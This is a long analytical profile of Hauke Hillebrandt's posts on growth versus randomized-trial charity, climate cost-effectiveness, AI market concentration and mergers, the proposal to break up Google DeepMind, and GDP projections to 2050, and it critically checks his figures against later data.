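# Hauke Hillebrandt on AI policy and the economics of AI

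## Hillebrandt's career and where AI fits among his priorities

Hauke Hillebrandt is an independent researcher who writes about artificial intelligence, economics and the choice between charitable causes, mostly on the EA Forum, the discussion site LessWrong and his own Substack newsletter. "EA" stands for effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping others that do the most good. Its members often debate which problems deserve money and work. Hillebrandt came to that debate through global poverty, and his run of posts on AI began only in 2023.

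Hillebrandt trained in cognitive neuroscience, not economics. According to *Hauke Hillebrandt*, a profile by the careers advice group 80,000 Hours, he studied cognitive psychology in Bremen and then took a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience at University College London, with a research fellowship in Joshua Greene's Moral Cognition Lab at Harvard along the way. He meant to stay in academia until his reading on the economics of science made him doubt that basic research was the best use of his career. So he applied to everything on 80,000 Hours' list of recommended careers: German members of parliament, consulting firms, a tech start-up and the Centre for Effective Altruism in Oxford. He became research director of Giving What We Can, a community of people who pledge part of their income to effective charities. Its website still lists two of his articles, one on bednets and malaria (2015)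 and one on what the typical person earns in different countries (2016).

He next joined the European arm of the Center for Global Development, a think tank. According to its biography of him, he worked there on trade policy and the center's Commitment to Development Index. The biography also lists his work in Oxford, where he advised very rich donors and led a team writing reports for Gordon Brown, then a UN envoy for education. By the end of 2019 he was writing the annual reviews of Let's Fund, a crowdfunding project that raised $1 million for the Center for Clean Energy Innovation.

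### Growth against randomized trials

Hillebrandt's most upvoted forum post, by a wide margin, is *Growth and the case against randomista development* (Hillebrandt, 2020), from January 2020. It challenges how effective altruists were fighting poverty. The forum lists only Hillebrandt as the author, but the draft, Halstead and Hillebrandt's *Growth and the case against randomistas*, lists John Halstead first. They use "randomista development" to mean recommending only what researchers can test in randomized controlled trials, which decide by chance who gets help. Their main example is the charity evaluator GiveWell, which directed $161 million to trial-backed charities in 2018.

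Hillebrandt and Halstead start by observing that income per head tracks most of what people want from life. They cite a 2016 paper by the economists Jones and Klenow, who built a broader measure of welfare from consumption, leisure, inequality and mortality. Some countries do much better or worse on this measure than on GDP per head (France has about 60% of American GDP per head but 92% of American welfare), yet the correlation between the two is 0.96. Hillebrandt and Halstead then ask what made rich countries rich. Nobody attributes the income gap between Denmark and Uganda to Denmark's greater use of bednets, deworming pills or cash transfers.

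A donor may have almost no influence on growth policy, so none of this shows that a donor should fund it. The two concede this and respond with a calculation borrowed largely from Lant Pritchett, a development economist at Oxford. They use as a benchmark the Graduation approach, a package of training, assets and health care for very poor households that returns about $1.60 for each dollar spent. Employing all the world's economists, 40,000 people at $150,000 a year, for fifty years cost $300 billion, so they must have produced $480 billion in benefits to match Graduation. China's growth acceleration from 1977 was worth about $14 trillion. The profession therefore beat the Graduation approach even if its only effect in those fifty years was to raise the chance of that acceleration by four percentage points.

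That is an average over a profession's whole history, though, and a donor needs to know what the next grant buys. For this the essay has an Indian think tank, ICRIER, which the Ford Foundation supported. Pritchett supposes a gift of $36 million that raised the chance of an effective think tank by 50%, and a think tank that raised the odds of India's reforms by 10%. The reforms added $3.6 trillion of output, so the expected benefit is

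0.5 × 0.1 × $3.6 trillion = $180 billion,

or $5,000 for each dollar given. With pessimistic chances of 10% and 1% the return is still a hundredfold. In their own spreadsheet Hillebrandt and Halstead put growth 2,918 times ahead of Graduation on the optimistic numbers. It comes out roughly level with trial-backed charity once they take the pessimistic chances, swap India's boom for a median one (Vietnam's, from 1989) and compare it with Malaria Consortium, which they rate at three times Graduation.

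The estimate ranges from "thousands of times better" to "about the same", and the biggest factor is a guess about political influence, which falls from 5% to 0.1% between the two cases. The $36 million is also an assumption. The estimate is a good argument for paying a few people to research the question, which is the paper's main proposal, but a much weaker one for moving the money straight away. The paper predicts that about four person-years of research would find something substantially better than GiveWell's top charities.

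Alexander Berger, who worked at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of effective altruist projects, objected in the comments that dollars are the wrong unit. People in rich countries may be 100 times richer than people in poor ones, but he doubted that their lives were even ten times better. He preferred to use the logarithm of income, which treats doubling anyone's income as equally good. Counting in raw dollars gives odd results. On one estimate of the gains, looser American zoning rules would be worth six times as much as the Indian growth episodes combined.

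Halstead replied that many of the great accelerations happened in countries that were then extremely poor. He added that deworming, which GiveWell rated the best way to raise the incomes of the extreme poor, explains almost none of the world's differences in income. The deworming point fails because a cheap pill can be the best use of the next dollar even if it has nothing to do with why Denmark is rich. The point about poor countries is stronger. If the people who gain from a boom are, say, five times richer than those in an aid programme, each extra dollar is worth a fifth as much to them on a logarithmic scale. That difference is much smaller than the factor of 50 between Pritchett's two guesses about influence.

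Other commenters challenged those guesses. A Brazilian living in Chile, posting as brunoparga, wrote that voters in such countries often do not want growth-friendly policies, that several of the famous successes came under authoritarian governments, and that foreigners who lobbied for growth would look like "greedy gringos". Another, cole_haus, argued that openly terrible policies were already at a historic low and that poor implementation and indifferent politicians hold countries back. Hillebrandt answered that a fifth of all countries, and a quarter of those in sub-Saharan Africa, still had bad policies. He thought specialized agencies could diagnose each country's bottleneck and perhaps help with implementation and even with indifference. His figures show that there is room for better policy, but the whole calculation also depends on the chance that an outsider's grant can get a government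 to adopt it, which they don't measure.

### Climate and inflation

Hillebrandt had compared two causes in economic terms before. In *Global development interventions are generally more effective than climate change interventions* (Hillebrandt, 2019), he took an estimate that a tonne of carbon dioxide does $417 of harm and divided it by 100 to get $4.17, reasoning that a dollar is worth at least 100 times as much to the very poor as to people in rich countries. By this measure, a climate charity that averts a tonne for $1 does about four times as much good per dollar as giving cash to the very poor, and one that needs $10 does less than half as much.

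An error originally gave the post the opposite conclusion and title, and he corrected both. In the revised model, climate work is anywhere from 0.00003% as effective as development work to 4,041 times as effective, depending on the harm per tonne, the price of averting it and how fast the value of money falls as people get richer. Benjamin Todd used a different model and found climate work about 80 times as effective. A later *Review of Climate Cost-Effectiveness Analyses* applied further fixes to Hillebrandt's model and found a near tie between global health and the forest charity Cool Earth, with the same enormous range. That range is too wide to support the word "generally" in Hillebrandt's title. Rethink Priorities' more recent *Can Climate Change Be More Cost-Effective than the Best GHD Interventions?* also identifies conditions under which climate donations look better.

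In March 2022 he applied the same reasoning to Open Philanthropy, which since 2014 had funded groups that advocated looser monetary and fiscal policy (lower interest rates and more public spending). He accepted that the programme might have done good overall, but criticised the 2021 grants because he thought extra stimulus at that point created few jobs and a lot of inflation. He argued that this lowered real wages, harmed poorer countries and contributed to a populist backlash at the polls.

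The manager of the grants asked Hillebrandt whether he thought anyone could reduce the risk of inflation without expecting more unemployment. He answered that this was not normally possible, but that the labour market had become so tight that cooling it need not put many people out of work. The weakest part of his argument is the effect of the grants, which he admitted was hard to estimate. He got round this by arguing that either the advocacy had worked and done harm, or it had not worked and Open Philanthropy could not count it as a success. His political forecast was only moderately accurate. He cited a naive extrapolation that had the Democrats losing more than 50 seats in the House. They lost the House that November, but by far fewer seats, and they kept the Senate.

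### How AI entered his work

AI already comes up in the comments under the growth essay. One commenter, cole_haus, guessed that growth was really competing with existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. cole_haus reasoned that people willing to make uncertain bets with high returns tend to be drawn to longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority.

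Hillebrandt replied that the two causes conflict less than one might fear. Growth in the high-tech sectors of rich countries is what speeds up dangerous technology, and Burundi catching up would hardly bring forward the risks from AI or biotechnology. Even if growth in poor countries did raise existential risk slightly, he wrote, it might be best to support it anyway and offset the increase with separate work on the risk, because a single project that serves both aims is harder to find than the best project for each. (The offset works only if somebody actually pays for it.)

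This is the closest he comes to saying how AI risk compares with other causes. He argues for funding them separately but doesn't say which should get more. He doesn't explicitly rank AI risk in the growth essay, the climate comparison, the macroeconomic critique or his forum profile.

Of the twenty posts that Hillebrandt's EA Forum page lists from October 2019 to June 2025, six concern AI. In autumn 2023 he posted twice on mergers and the advantages of big firms, and once to share the Bletchley Declaration, the statement that governments signed at Britain's AI safety summit. In spring 2024 he asked whether to break up Google DeepMind and projected incomes in 2050 with transformative AI in mind, meaning AI that changes the economy and society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. (A paper by Ross Gruetzemacher and Jess Whittlestone, as summarized by BlueDot Impact (2024), uses the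 term for a milder change, on the scale of electricity.) In June 2025 he asked whether AI is a bubble.

Hillebrandt's LessWrong page lists three more posts from the summer of 2023. One reports that the British prime minister had put $125 million into AI safety. Another proposes testing models more and more often as their training uses more compute, the computing power needed to train or run a model. The third links to an overview of catastrophic risks.

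Hillebrandt's description of himself also changed. What seems to be an older profile, from when he had fewer forum points, lists his topics as global priorities research, longtermism, global catastrophic risks and economics. The newer one lists "AI and other EA topics", with only global priorities research and economics in brackets. Neither this change nor the six posts out of twenty is good evidence of how he ranks his priorities, because people write where they think they have something to add. In one comment, for example, he called mergers and acquisitions "underexplored in EA", which is a reason to write about them regardless of one's views on AI risk.

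The overview Hillebrandt linked to in August 2023, BlueDot Impact's *Overview of how AI might exacerbate long-running catastrophic risks*, has no personal byline, and the syllabus for its course, *AI Governance (Q3 2023 Cohort)*, lists it under the organization's name. Much of it consists of excerpts from two earlier academic overviews, so it is evidence of what Hillebrandt thought worth reading, not of his own views. The forum's 2023 reading lists on AI policy and lab practices are Zach Stein-Perlman's, not Hillebrandt's. *Ideas for AI labs* (Stein-Perlman, 2023) cites the other list, *AI policy ideas*, as Stein-Perlman's own work.

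The compilers at BlueDot Impact cover only old dangers that AI could make worse and leave more novel ones to the rest of the course. They begin with bioterrorism, where AI could raise the risk mainly by giving more people the necessary skills. By one estimate 30,000 people can already create new pathogens, and AI assistants could multiply that number. Specialized biological design tools could instead help experts make something deadlier than any known pathogen. The most concrete evidence comes from chemistry. In 2022 researchers changed a drug-design AI system to reward toxicity instead of penalizing it, and within six hours they had 40,000 candidate chemical weapons.

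Disinformation is on the list because a misinformed society copes badly with every other catastrophe. Language models make propaganda cheap to produce and tailor to each reader, and people may come to trust a chatbot as they would a friend.

The worry about nuclear war is that AI could weaken deterrence, which depends on each side's ability to strike back after an attack. AI might help a state find submarines, hit mobile missile launchers or shoot down the missiles fired in reply. The compilers note that the technical case on submarines is disputed and that missile defence has always been very hard. They also mention that commanders may trust a machine's advice too much, and that rapid shifts in power can tempt a state to attack a rival before the rival grows too strong.

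They list race dynamics under coordination failures, meaning the pressure on AI developers to move faster and take less care because rivals might get ahead. The same pressure could erode anything else people value but that slows a competitor down, such as privacy or relative equality. AI systems bargaining for their owners could also fail to reach a deal that would suit everyone, because each side has reason to bluff and neither can bind itself to keep a promise. The last heading covers risks nobody has thought of yet. The inventors of the combustion engine, for example, could hardly have foreseen strategic bombers or climate change.

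The passage closest to Hillebrandt's own later posts is about concentrated power. The leading seller of broadly capable AI might offer most customers the best deal on a wide range of services, and so take most of the market. Few firms have the data centres and data to compete. If AI also replaces most workers, wealth collects in a few hands, which makes seizing the state more tempting, while automated surveillance and weapons make control of the state easier to keep. The passage gives no estimate of how likely any of these steps is.

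## Mergers, market power and the case for breaking up Google DeepMind

Two months after linking to that overview, Hillebrandt (2023) made his own case in *AI Competition* that AI will concentrate economic power. He blamed Big Tech, meaning Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Facebook and a few others. On LessWrong, the series' two posts scored −1 and 2 and drew no comments.

Hillebrandt expected the AI market to concentrate in the long run, though he granted that patents expire and know-how spreads. His series opens with evidence that seems to suggest otherwise. After ChatGPT came out, share prices rose much faster at firms whose staff were likely to use AI a lot, such as those in finance and management. He put the extra market value at about $3.5 trillion, though part of it had only moved from losing firms to winning ones. Some people also argued that Big Tech had no lasting advantage, because open-source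 models need little compute and keep improving.

His reasoning is roughly this. Large firms already own the data centres, the data and the customers. A start-up with a better model needs all three, so it sells itself to a large firm or gives one a stake. Investors see this and stop backing newcomers in the same line of business, which leaves the large firms with fewer challengers. The series summary also blames economies of scale, access to talent and tax avoidance, but only mergers get a post of their own. (He later wrote that language models would become interchangeable products, which fits badly with a market that a few firms control.)

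### Do the start-up counts show kill zones?

The post *M&A in AI* (Hillebrandt, 2023) claims that every Big Tech firm has bought ten or more competing AI start-ups since 2010 and that these purchases created kill zones. A kill zone is a part of the market where start-ups struggle to raise money because investors expect a dominant firm to buy or crush them. As evidence, Hillebrandt cites the number of newly funded AI start-ups worldwide, which rose from 500 in 2013 to 1,200 in 2018 and then fell to 746 in 2021.

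The 746 appears in Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2022* (2022) and was already out of date when Hillebrandt used it. The next edition, *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* (2023), came out six months before his post and gave 1,669 for the same year. By then the data provider, NetBase Quid, was tracking over 8 million companies, up from over 6 million. The 2025 edition, whose figures MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026) reprints, gives 1,234 for 2018 and 1,876 for 2021, a rise of about 50% where Hillebrandt's figures showed a fall of almost 40%.

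Even the old numbers weren't clear evidence of kill zones. In 2021 private investment in AI more than doubled, to $93.5 billion, and the average deal grew by 81%, while the number of funding rounds under $50 million barely changed (2,102 in 2020 and 2,120 in 2021). Tech Brew (2022) reported that most of the money was going to mature firms. Investors seem to have put more into companies that had already proved themselves, which would reduce the share of newcomers even if Google had no effect.

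Settling the question requires comparing markets where a giant bought a company with similar markets where none did, which a worldwide count can't do. Koski, Kässi and Braesemann made this comparison in *Killers on the road of emerging start-ups*, using data from 2002 to 2021 on 744 product categories in the United States and Europe. They found that after Google, Apple, Facebook, Amazon, Microsoft or IBM first bought a company in a market, fewer new firms entered and venture funding fell. One explanation, from earlier work by Kamepalli and colleagues, is that early users hold off on adopting a new product if they expect a giant to absorb it, so the start-up wins fewer customers and is worth less to investors. Braesemann (2026), in *When big tech plays like Man United*, compares the giants to a rich football club that signs its rivals' best young players.

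So there is better evidence for kill zones than Hillebrandt offered, but it isn't conclusive. Koski and colleagues note that investors may simply lose interest once a large company has bought the best company in a market, and they cite a study in which venture funding rose for a few quarters after such purchases. Their data also end before ChatGPT's release and cover technology in general.

The number of new AI companies has kept growing since then. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 3,499 newly funded AI companies in 2025, 71% more than the year before. But the money has become more concentrated. The average investment rose 46% to $66.5 million, and 28 rounds exceeded $1 billion, up from 15. This supports Hillebrandt's worry about a few dominant firms better than his start-up counts did, but some of the firms raising those billions are the ones he expected Big Tech to hold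 back.

### Part-owned labs

Hillebrandt thought that the leading AI labs had been forced to sell stakes to Big Tech at low prices. By his figures, Microsoft got 49% of OpenAI for $13 billion and Google got 10% of Anthropic for $0.3 billion. He argued that in a more competitive market, Anthropic and DeepMind could have bought the compute and data they needed and pulled ahead of Big Tech. He added that Demis Hassabis, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, who run DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, were not even billionaires.

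He was right about the price. Investors valued Anthropic at $183 billion in September 2025, so a tenth of it would have been worth about 60 times what Google paid, though later share issues dilute early stakes and would have reduced that gain. But selling stakes didn't stop Anthropic from becoming a serious rival to its shareholders. Oninvest's *Who will be out of work and how much money is in AI* cites annual revenues from the 2026 index of about $25 billion for OpenAI and $19 billion for Anthropic. By July 2026 their combined annualized revenue had reached $100 billion, according to Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Anthropic has also filed to sell shares to the public, and amended the filing in November 2026. Hillebrandt's worry now holds only in that Google and Amazon, as shareholders, still gain from Anthropic's success.

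Competition authorities have mostly left these partnerships alone. Hillebrandt had described OpenAI as legally independent but controlled by Microsoft in practice. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority concluded in March 2025 that Microsoft had influence over OpenAI but not control, so the merger rules didn't apply. It had already closed its inquiry into Google's partnership with Anthropic in November 2024. The US Justice Department had asked a court to make Google sell its stakes in AI companies, but dropped the demand in March 2025.

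Hillebrandt gives the most evidence against his own side when he discusses common ownership, where the same investors hold shares in several competing firms. Google owns DeepMind and part of Anthropic, and institutional investors own about 75% of Microsoft. An owner of two rivals gains little when one takes customers from the other, so common ownership can weaken competition and innovation. But a firm's discoveries often help its competitors too, and the firm normally ignores that benefit when it sets its research budget. Shareholders who also own the competitors would want it to spend more.

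Hillebrandt cites a finding that where such leaks are large, moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of common ownership is associated with 13% more patents, weighted by citations. The finding is a correlation and does not measure effects on prices. It also applies better to an investment fund with shares across an industry than to Google, which runs one lab and owns part of another. Patents may also be a poor measure of innovation in AI, and Hillebrandt marks them as "less important now" for Microsoft in his table of company strategies.

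### Who should have to prove harm

Hillebrandt proposes to reverse the burden of proof in merger cases, so that the firms would have to show that a purchase wouldn't harm competition, rather than the regulator having to show that it would. This is attractive because harm is hardest to prove when the target is young and nobody knows whether it would have become a rival. But the firms can't know that either, so a strict version of the rule would amount to a ban on such purchases. A ban would hurt some of the start-ups it is meant to protect, since many investors back them in the hope of selling to a larger company.

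Hillebrandt does not specify which deals the rule covers or what counts as proof, and much depends on both. His post itself opens with the economist Richard Thaler's warning that "it is hard to favor unspecified changes in the rules".

The rule could also miss the deals that Big Tech now prefers. In July 2025 Google hired key staff from the coding start-up Windsurf and paid $2.4 billion to license its technology, without buying the company. Haekens (2026), in *Reverse Acquihires in AI*, discusses such deals under the heading "the new big tech playbook", and Advisor Perspectives (2026) describes them as a way to avoid antitrust scrutiny. The Federation of American Scientists warns that they could leave smaller start-ups short of funding, because venture funds depend on a few very profitable sales or stock market listings. This resembles Hillebrandt's kill zone, but without a merger. Regulators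 can still review some of these deals. In September 2024 the CMA ruled that Microsoft's hiring of staff from Inflection, another start-up on Hillebrandt's list, counted as a merger, and then cleared it.

### The proposal on DeepMind

In *Should we break up Google DeepMind?*, Hillebrandt (2024) applied these ideas to Google. Google bought DeepMind, a London AI lab, in January 2014 and merged it with its other main lab, Google Brain, in 2023. Hillebrandt wants regulators to review the purchase and the merger, and to consider a break-up.

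Hillebrandt says no American, European or British authority examined Google's 2014 purchase of DeepMind. Merger rules often apply only above a certain revenue, and DeepMind was valuable but had almost none. Britain has narrowed this gap. Since January 2025 the Competition and Markets Authority has been able to review a purchase by any firm with a third of a market and over £350 million in British turnover, even if the target has no revenue, as long as it has some link to the UK.

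That doesn't help with a deal from 2014, because the CMA normally has four months to act once a completed merger is public. Hillebrandt guessed that British powers to demand information about old deals might reach back only ten years, and that period had ended three months before he posted.

His precedents are weak too. He cites the CMA's order that Facebook sell Giphy, a library of animated images, to show that regulators can intervene between companies with the same owner. But Facebook had only recently bought Giphy, whereas Google had owned both Brain and DeepMind for nine years. He also cites Kustomer as proof that a spin-off is possible, but Facebook agreed to spin it off. He has better support from economists at Imperial College, who name Google DeepMind as a merger that regulators could undo, and from a Brookings paper that accepts breaking up AI firms as a last resort.

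*Should we break up Google DeepMind?* gives five grounds for an investigation. One is market dominance, and its evidence is that Google publishes more high-quality AI research than any university. Publishing is an odd sign of monopoly because it gives ideas away. OpenAI, for example, built ChatGPT on research that Google had published.

The post's boldest figure is its claim that about 85% of the innovations behind the AI boom came from Google DeepMind. It comes from an interview with Hassabis, the lab's chief executive, so it is his estimate of his own company's record. In a later interview on Versolexis, he credits about 90% of the breakthroughs to Google Brain, Google Research and DeepMind together. Much of that credit belongs to teams that weren't part of DeepMind before 2023.

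Hillebrandt's claim that DeepMind accounts for 80% of Britain's 8% share of citations to top AI papers is better supported. Verdict reports that Britain's share falls from 7.84% to 1.86% without DeepMind, so DeepMind accounts for 76% of it. However, the sample is only 100 papers. A country that depends this much on one lab might want to end the lab's foreign ownership, or it might be afraid to disrupt the lab.

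The tax argument for a break-up is that Google pays only about $60 million a year in British tax on billions in profit, and DeepMind only about $1 million. DeepMind's income comes almost entirely from other parts of Google, at prices Google sets, and Google wrote off $1.5 billion of DeepMind's debt. An independent DeepMind would have to charge market prices, so a break-up would help a little with tax. But DeepMind made losses for years, which explains much of its low tax bill, and tax authorities can challenge internal prices without splitting a company.

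Hillebrandt argues that a break-up would serve the public interest because DeepMind's work improves YouTube's recommendations and so polarizes voters. Even if that is true, YouTube could hire other engineers after a break-up. He also cites privacy cases as evidence of consumer harm, including DeepMind's access to the records of 1.6 million NHS patients. These complaints are serious, but they are matters for data protection law.

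On national security, he suggests that Britain could use its National Security and Investment Act against DeepMind because Google is a large American defence contractor, though he concedes that the Act reaches back only to 2020. He also cites two examples from the chip industry. He says regulators stopped Nvidia from buying the chip designer Arm on security grounds, and he quotes a description of the American ban on chip exports to China as the most aggressive US foreign policy in 20 years. Security was only part of the Arm case. Britain examined the deal's security implications, but the American regulator sued over competition concerns. In both posts he also asks governments to study the security implications of Arm's "future IPO", although Arm had already gone public in September 2023, before either post appeared.

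### Bell Labs, Intel and Microsoft

Hillebrandt then takes three historical cases from Smith's essay *Would breaking up Google really do any good?*, and they don't all favour a break-up. Bell Labs invented the transistor and much else with the profits of a telephone monopoly, much as Google's advertising pays for DeepMind. After the United States broke up the monopoly, the lab declined, and American telecoms eventually fell behind China's Huawei. But pressure from regulators had helped long before the break-up did damage. Bell's inventions spread so widely because the government made it license them cheaply to settle an antitrust case.

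Hillebrandt argues for splitting Google by comparing it to Intel, which dominated computer chips, grew complacent and missed the markets for mobile and AI chips. He feared that Google would do the same while it lived off advertising, and thought that losing the ad business might push it into AI. Competition pushed it instead. According to Fortune (2026), Google merged Brain and DeepMind in 2023 in response to rivals such as ChatGPT, and Hassabis says of Google's search business, "If we don't disrupt ourselves, someone else will." Hillebrandt wants regulators to review that merger, although Google used it to counter the complacency he feared.

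Microsoft escaped a break-up and accepted a settlement that restricted its contracts and made it share technical information. (Hillebrandt mistakenly writes that the settlement limited its profits.) It later became a leader in cloud computing and OpenAI's main partner. Hillebrandt concludes that ordering Google to stop particular practices might work better than splitting it.

In September 2025 Amit Mehta, an American judge who had earlier ruled that Google illegally maintained a monopoly in search, refused to make it sell its Chrome browser. He banned exclusive distribution deals, including for its AI app Gemini, and ordered Google to share some search data with competitors. A month later the UK's Competition and Markets Authority gave Google "strategic market status" in search, which lets the regulator set rules for Google's conduct. Neither decision separated DeepMind from Google.

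### Would a break-up make AI safer?

The post hardly mentions the dangers of AI, but most of the discussion on the EA Forum was about them. One commenter suspected that safety was the real motive and asked Hillebrandt to say so. Antitrust action normally aims to give customers a better deal. Cutting DeepMind off from Google's money and compute would make it a weaker competitor. That would be bad for customers, but it might be good for safety because scaling up models would cost more. A breakup would also free DeepMind from Google's pressure to race.

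Another commenter had assumed the plan would instead make AI riskier by worsening race dynamics. Brain and DeepMind had been separate less than a year before, so a break-up would probably make them competitors, and every additional competitor makes it harder to agree on slowing down. Companies that had just lost billions to an antitrust ruling would also be afraid to discuss a slowdown with each other. The first commenter replied that DeepMind and OpenAI would find it easier to agree than Google and Microsoft, whose leaders care less about AI risk. Someone else pointed out that a lab funded by advertising can move slowly, while a spun-off lab would need products to sell.

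Later events have weakened the cost-of-scaling argument most. It assumes that an independent DeepMind would struggle to raise money, yet in 2025 OpenAI raised $40 billion in one round and Anthropic $13 billion. A lab with DeepMind's record could surely have found backers, and Google would have kept its data centres and hired new researchers. The worry about commercial pressure is more plausible, given how fast OpenAI and Anthropic have increased their sales. Still, Google joined the race once ChatGPT appeared, despite its advertising income.

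The case for independence is stronger on other grounds. *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, a 2026 commentary, describes how Google agreed to let the US military use its models for almost anything, including autonomous weapons, although Hassabis had sold DeepMind on the condition that something like this would not happen. An independent DeepMind could at least have made that decision itself.

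Hillebrandt answered that he had only asked for the question to be looked into, and that he wasn't sure whether a break-up would increase or reduce the risks from AI. That is a fair description of the post, which asks for reviews throughout and ends with arguments on both sides. He also suggested that a break-up might be "more elegant" than pausing AI, because a pause definitely leaves customers worse off, while breaking up a monopoly normally helps them. It is hard to see how a break-up could both make AI safer and help customers. If it slows AI enough to matter for safety, customers lose from the delay, as they would in a pause, but if it makes AI cheaper and better through competition, it probably intensifies the race to develop AI.

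The fear that antitrust law would discourage cooperation has since proved justified, even though Google has not been broken up. In September 2026 Amodei called for a slowdown in AI development, and Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk backed the call. On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that this public support amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, September 2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

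Company lawyers will now think of the lawsuit whenever a rival proposes a joint safety measure, even though it is only an allegation. A break-up would have added another company to those talks without removing the legal risk. Clearer rules might reduce that risk. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), most of the antitrust experts who responded opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators on what competitors may discuss.

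## Economic growth to 2050, with and without transformative AI

*GDP per capita in 2050* (Hillebrandt, 2024) aims to show how different the world could look by mid-century even if AI never transforms it. It uses GDP per capita at purchasing power parity, which is a country's output per person adjusted for differences in prices between countries. Hillebrandt calls the projected growth a "soft lower bound" on how much the world will change. He claims only that this future would be surprisingly different from today, not that it is more likely than one with transformative AI.

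### Three projections

Most of the numbers in *GDP per capita in 2050* come from a model that the accounting firm PwC published in 2017. It is a simplified Solow model, the textbook kind in which output depends on the workforce, its education, the stock of machines and buildings, and technology. These are its results for three countries, with the growth rates they imply:

| GDP per capita | 2020 | 2024 | 2030 | 2050 | Growth a year, 2020–2050 |
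|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $60,000 | $68,000 | $66,000 | $88,000 | 1.3% |
| China | $19,000 | $20,000 | $27,000 | $43,000 | 2.8% |
| India | $8,000 | $8,000 | $13,000 | $26,000 | 4.0% |

By 2050, the average Chinese person would be about as well off as the average Japanese person is now. Hillebrandt warns that a typical person's income is only about a third of GDP per capita, because incomes are unequal.

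He compared PwC's model with two others. Gapminder, a Swedish statistics foundation, based its 2021 projections on the IMF's forecasts up to 2026 and then assumed that every country's growth converges on 2% a year. Goldman Sachs's 2022 model does not adjust for local prices. It puts China at only $25,000 per person in 2050, below South Korea's $29,000 today, so Chinese people might live like the Japanese but afford fewer imports than South Koreans can today.

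Hillebrandt reports correlations above 0.9 between the models, but this is weak reassurance, because any two models in which America stays richer than Nigeria will correlate strongly, whatever they imply about growth. India's GDP in 2050 is $44 trillion in PwC's model and $28 trillion in Gapminder's. The first figure is almost a third higher than America's $34 trillion, and the second is lower. Hillebrandt's statement that the two economies will be equally big fits only the average.

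Newer forecasts are also less certain for developing economies. Liu and McKibbin (2025), in *Long-Term Projections of the World Economy*, surveyed existing forecasts and found that they mostly agree about advanced economies but vary considerably for developing ones. Kenny and Gehan, in *Scenarios for Future Global Growth to 2050*, also expect poorer countries to keep catching up, but with a wide range of outcomes.

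The 2024 column appears to show actual incomes, so it provides an early test of the projections. Income in the United States had already passed its projection for 2030, while incomes in India and China had barely changed. The pandemic and different base years for prices may explain part of this. Still, India's income per person would now have to grow by about 4.6% a year to reach $26,000 by 2050.

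### Ordinary growth and explosive growth

The 32 countries in the table produced $116 trillion in 2020 and would produce $259 trillion in 2050. That is 2.2 times as much, or growth of about 2.7% a year. For the fast case Hillebrandt quotes the philosopher William MacAskill, who thinks it "not crazy" that growth rates could rise tenfold, so that the world economy would double every 2.5 years. Thirty years have room for twelve doublings:

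2¹² = 4,096.

This is growth of 32% a year, which would turn $116 trillion into about $475,000 trillion and make the disagreement about India minor by comparison.

Growth could also fall short of the lower bound. Hillebrandt extended the long decline in world growth, from about 5% a year in the 1960s to 2.5% in the 2010s, and got 2% in 2030 and 1% in 2050. On that path the economy would grow to about 1.7 times its size in thirty years. The comparison is rough, since world growth is usually higher when economists adjust for local prices. Liu and McKibbin likewise expect growth per person to keep slowing as populations age and technology advances more slowly.

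One commenter called the projection "extremely optimistic" because it left out pollution, biodiversity, energy costs and the break-up of global trade, and doubted that growth would reach even this supposed minimum. Hillebrandt replied that he was describing an optimistic business-as-usual scenario without catastrophes such as a new cold war, that growth might decouple from environmental damage, and that the models closely match the IMF's projections. The economists in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* raised some of the same concerns, naming trade wars, climate change, political instability and ageing among the things that would hold back growth up to 2050, even with help from AI.

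An optimistic scenario can't be a lower bound on growth, though it might be one on change, because a cold war or an ecological disaster would also transform the world. But the income figures would then not describe the minimum change.

### The loop between growth and AI

Hillebrandt thinks that economic growth speeds up AI progress, which may in turn speed up growth. As countries get richer, more of their people become researchers. If India and China had as many researchers per head in 2050 as Russia and Japan have today, the world's research workforce of 10 million would double. Research budgets also grow, because countries spend around 2% of GDP on research and rich ones spend more. Some of the extra researchers and money go into better algorithms and cheaper compute. Everyone can use a new idea at once, so doubling the inputs to research can more than double output.

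The second half of the loop is much stronger than the first. Hillebrandt cites a report in which the research group Epoch AI attributes the economic slowdown since the mid-twentieth century to falling population growth. AI workers don't have this limit, because factories can build more chips and anyone can copy software. Their number could grow along with the economy until it hits physical bottlenecks.

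Doubling the number of researchers by 2050 means adding only about 2.3% a year. Hillebrandt also cites estimates that the most expensive training run will cost no more than about 1% of US GDP. In his table, ordinary growth raises that ceiling from $200 billion to only $340 billion in thirty years.

He also warns that growth automatically funds more work on risky technologies such as synthetic biology and AI, because governments tie some budgets to GDP. NATO members agreed to spend 2% of GDP on defence, at least a fifth of it on major equipment and related research, and the EU and Britain have set targets for research spending. This warning is in tension with his remark under the 2020 growth essay that poor countries catching up would hardly bring forward the risks from AI. Growth in Burundi may not bring them forward, but in the loop most of the new researchers come from India and China.

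An appendix contains what he calls a "rough and unfinished" causal model of growth, democracy, education, peace and existential risk. In the model, growth and peace promote each other, democracy promotes both, and growth perhaps promotes democracy. Education raises growth about three times as much as democracy does, and intense wars between states cut annual growth by 0.18 to 2.77 percentage points. The richest autocracies have a 4% chance of becoming democratic in a given year, compared with 2% for the poorest, though he notes that the evidence on growth and democracy is mixed.

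In the sketch, growth also makes existential catastrophe less likely, but Hillebrandt warns in the main text that growth funds dangerous technology. He never weighs the two effects, so the model can't show whether faster growth makes the world safer. He also warns that everything in the model is correlated with everything else, which makes cause and effect hard to separate.

### When transformative AI might arrive

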